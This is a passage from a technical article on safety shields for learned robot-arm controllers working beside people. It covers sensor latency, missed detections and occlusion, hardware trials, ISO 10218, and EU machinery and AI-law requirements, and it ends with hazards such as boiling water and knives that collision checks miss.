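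If the program accounts for the delay, the arm only has to slow down earlier. Otherwise the proof is wrong, because the shield approves a motion as if the hand were 34 centimetres away when it may be only 24. In the worst case, the hand meets the gripper nearly 50 milliseconds before the arm stops. With the braking limits used earlier and the gripper 80 centimetres from the joint, the gripper is still moving at almost 0.3 metres per second at contact.

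A simple way to measure the delay is to fix a target to the arm, swing the arm, and compare the target position measured by the camera with the one calculated from the joint angles. At 1 metre per second, a lag of 50 milliseconds appears as a 5-centimetre offset that vanishes when the arm stops. An offset that remains comes from poor calibration. The shield must allow for the longest delay, not the typical one, so the test should run for hours with the network and the computer as busy as they will be in use.

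### Cameras, motion capture and people out of sight

Most of the hardware evidence comes from experiments that use motion capture, which is far more accurate than the sensors a factory would normally have. Thumm and colleagues note that their method can also use laser scanners and depth cameras, as long as error and delay are bounded. But motion capture usually tracks reflective markers, so it would not detect a visitor who isn't wearing any, and the arm would approach that person at full speed.

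A camera needs no markers, but the software that finds people in its images is usually a neural network, which sometimes misses someone. If it detects a person in 99.9% of images and the camera takes 30 a second, it misses about 108 images an hour. One missed image is harmless if the shield keeps the last known position and lets the region around it grow for another 33 milliseconds, which adds 7 centimetres. It is dangerous if the program takes "no person detected" to mean that nobody is there. Misses also tend to come in runs, because a network that fails to detect someone in a certain posture will probably fail again in the next image.

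The same rule applies when something blocks the view. If the arm hides a hand for 0.3 seconds, the region where the hand could be grows by 60 centimetres in every direction, and the arm has to stop if it is close by. It may then stay stopped because it is still blocking the view. A second camera on the other side solves this better than any change to the shield. The program also has to assume that a person no sensor has detected yet could step out from behind any cabinet, unless the designer arranges the room so that nobody can.

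Thumm, Pelat and Althoff met this problem in their Safety Gym experiments, where one obstacle could hide another from the robot's simulated laser scanner. They note that set-based predictions can cover hidden obstacles but enlarge the predicted regions and make the shield more restrictive. They instead gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had only the scanner. This is fair for comparing policies, but a real robot has no source of exact positions for hidden obstacles, so the lack of collisions in these experiments doesn't show that the shield can handle occlusion.

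### What robots have done beside people

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff trained their policies in simulation and then ran them on a real Schunk arm beside a person. In their video, the shielded arm completes its reaching task, which shows that the shield and the policy work together on hardware. The video doesn't include the number of hours, people or near misses needed to estimate the risk.

SARA shield has better measurements, but in those tests the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place route rather than a learned policy. This doesn't affect the proof, but a fixed route tests a much smaller range of motions than a policy that explores.

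The clearest trial of a learned policy with a person in the workspace used ATACOM, the method that restricts a robot's directions of movement. Liu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to deliver a cup while keeping it upright, then ran it on a TIAGo++, a mobile robot with two arms. In each of 25 trials, a person reached for an object while looking at a phone and ignoring the robot. The robot never hit the person, and it succeeded in 96% of trials. The closest distance between them averaged about 18.5 centimetres. The cup held sugar instead of water, and motion capture located the person. The researchers say the method needs perfect perception and a very accurate tracking controller. Twenty-five trials without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11% per trial.

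In all these cases the robot had finished learning before anyone stood next to it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish *safe exploration* during learning from *safe execution* of what a robot has learned, and nearly all the hardware evidence near people concerns safe execution. No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to show an arm learning by reinforcement learning on real hardware while a person worked within its reach. The 2017 work by Pham and colleagues, who trained a UR5 next to a cake, is probably still the closest example.

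Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Training on the real robot would take too long, somebody has to reset the scene after each episode, and random exploration can strain the motors. A million RL steps of 200 milliseconds would keep a person beside the arm for seven working days. Safety is another reason. Their simulated training with the person included about nine collisions on average over two million steps, which is low for exploration, but on a real robot each collision would have hit a person.

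A shield with a valid proof would also guarantee safety during training on hardware. There is still little reason to train that way, because simulated training costs so little and the assumptions about sensors and braking have been tested with people for so few hours.

### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1, now in its third edition, covers the robot itself, and part 2, now in its second, covers complete applications. The rules for collaborative work used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, part 2 now contains those rules, although ISO (2025) still presents the specification as a companion document. A claim of compliance should therefore name the document and edition.

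Thumm and colleagues used the final draft of part 2, which limits the force, pressure and energy of a contact. The draft treats the first half second of a contact separately because the peak force matters then, while a longer contact has to stay below the onset of pain. They found no ISO standard with force limits for sharp objects, so complying with ISO standards isn't enough to justify a shield's settings for a sharp tool.

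Learned controllers don't appear in the published summaries of the revision. The Robot Report, a trade publication, lists new requirements for design and operating modes, clearer rules on functional safety, cybersecurity, and robots for collaborative use. *Functional safety* concerns the parts of a control system that people's safety depends on, and how often those parts may fail. An assessor would presumably treat a learned policy as untrusted software and ask whether the safety functions work whatever the policy outputs.

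### Why a fixed shield is easier to certify

IBF Solutions describes two classes of industrial robots. The first has reduced control requirements, usually performance level b. The second has stricter requirements and should include the vast majority of industrial robots. Level b allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of continuous operation for one robot.

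Engineers avoid such tests for conventional safety functions by inspecting the design, calculating failure rates from the components and testing the specified behaviour. A fixed shield suits this approach because its rules are explicit, its code doesn't change, and one assessment covers every policy that runs behind it. A learned safety function has no comparable rules to inspect, so the safety case depends more on hours of testing. Those hours count only for the version tested, so testing must start again if the network's weights change.

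Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield certifiable, which doesn't mean it has been certified. A product would also need sensors, computers and motor controllers that fail safely, because a proof about geometry doesn't cover hardware faults such as a broken cable.

### EU law on self-learning safety components

EU law makes the same distinction. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the current Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories for which an outside body must assess conformity. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in.

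A learned policy behind a fixed shield should fall outside these categories, since the policy doesn't perform the safety function. The shield is still a safety function and has to meet the ordinary requirements. A fixed shield that depends on a learned person detector is harder to classify. EUROGIP names vision systems that detect humans among the AI devices that can affect a machine's safety. It is less clear whether a network still counts as "self-evolving" if the manufacturer freezes its weights before sale, so the manufacturer should settle that with the assessor early.

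The rules changed again in July 2026, when Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. Until there are, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards where they cover the same requirements, and the essential health and safety requirements apply in full.

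The European Union also wants to let member states allow tests of such high-risk systems under real conditions. Such a state must first adopt a framework with detailed requirements, and it must notify the Commission. This could eventually provide a legal route for testing a learned safety function around people.

### Hazards that a collision check misses

All the tests so far concern where the arm is and how hard it could hit someone. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for robots controlled by large AI models. People can trick such robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need several layers of protection that take context into account. In the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most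 risks.

The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water. The movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A shield that tracks only the arm and the person's body would allow both, because the gripper never comes near the child.

An arm that halts with the kettle tilted keeps pouring, so the standstill at the end of every failsafe trajectory is no longer a safe state. A pan at 200 degrees causes a similar problem in the contact modes, because it burns whoever it touches even at 5 millimetres per second, when it has almost no kinetic energy.

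SARA shield bases its energy limits on the most dangerous shape stored for each link, and for the last link that shape depends on the tool. If the setting is "blunt" and the robot picks up a knife, the shield allows a trapped hand to receive about 25 times the energy limit for an edge.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three kinds of safety. *Action safety* means obeying physical limits, *decision safety* means that the action makes sense in its context, and *human-centred safety* means that it fits what people intend and expect. Shields for robot arms provide action safety.

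A robot still needs a collision shield, although the objection is right about what the shield leaves out. A model that recognises a boiling kettle will sometimes be wrong, and the arm must still stop before it hits someone when that happens. Many object hazards can also be handled with ordinary engineering. In a workshop with a known list of parts, the program can store a shape, temperature and permitted tilt for each object, forbid contact while the gripper holds anything hot or sharp, and end a pour by turning the kettle upright before the arm comes to rest. This is much harder in a kitchen, where nobody can list the objects in advance.
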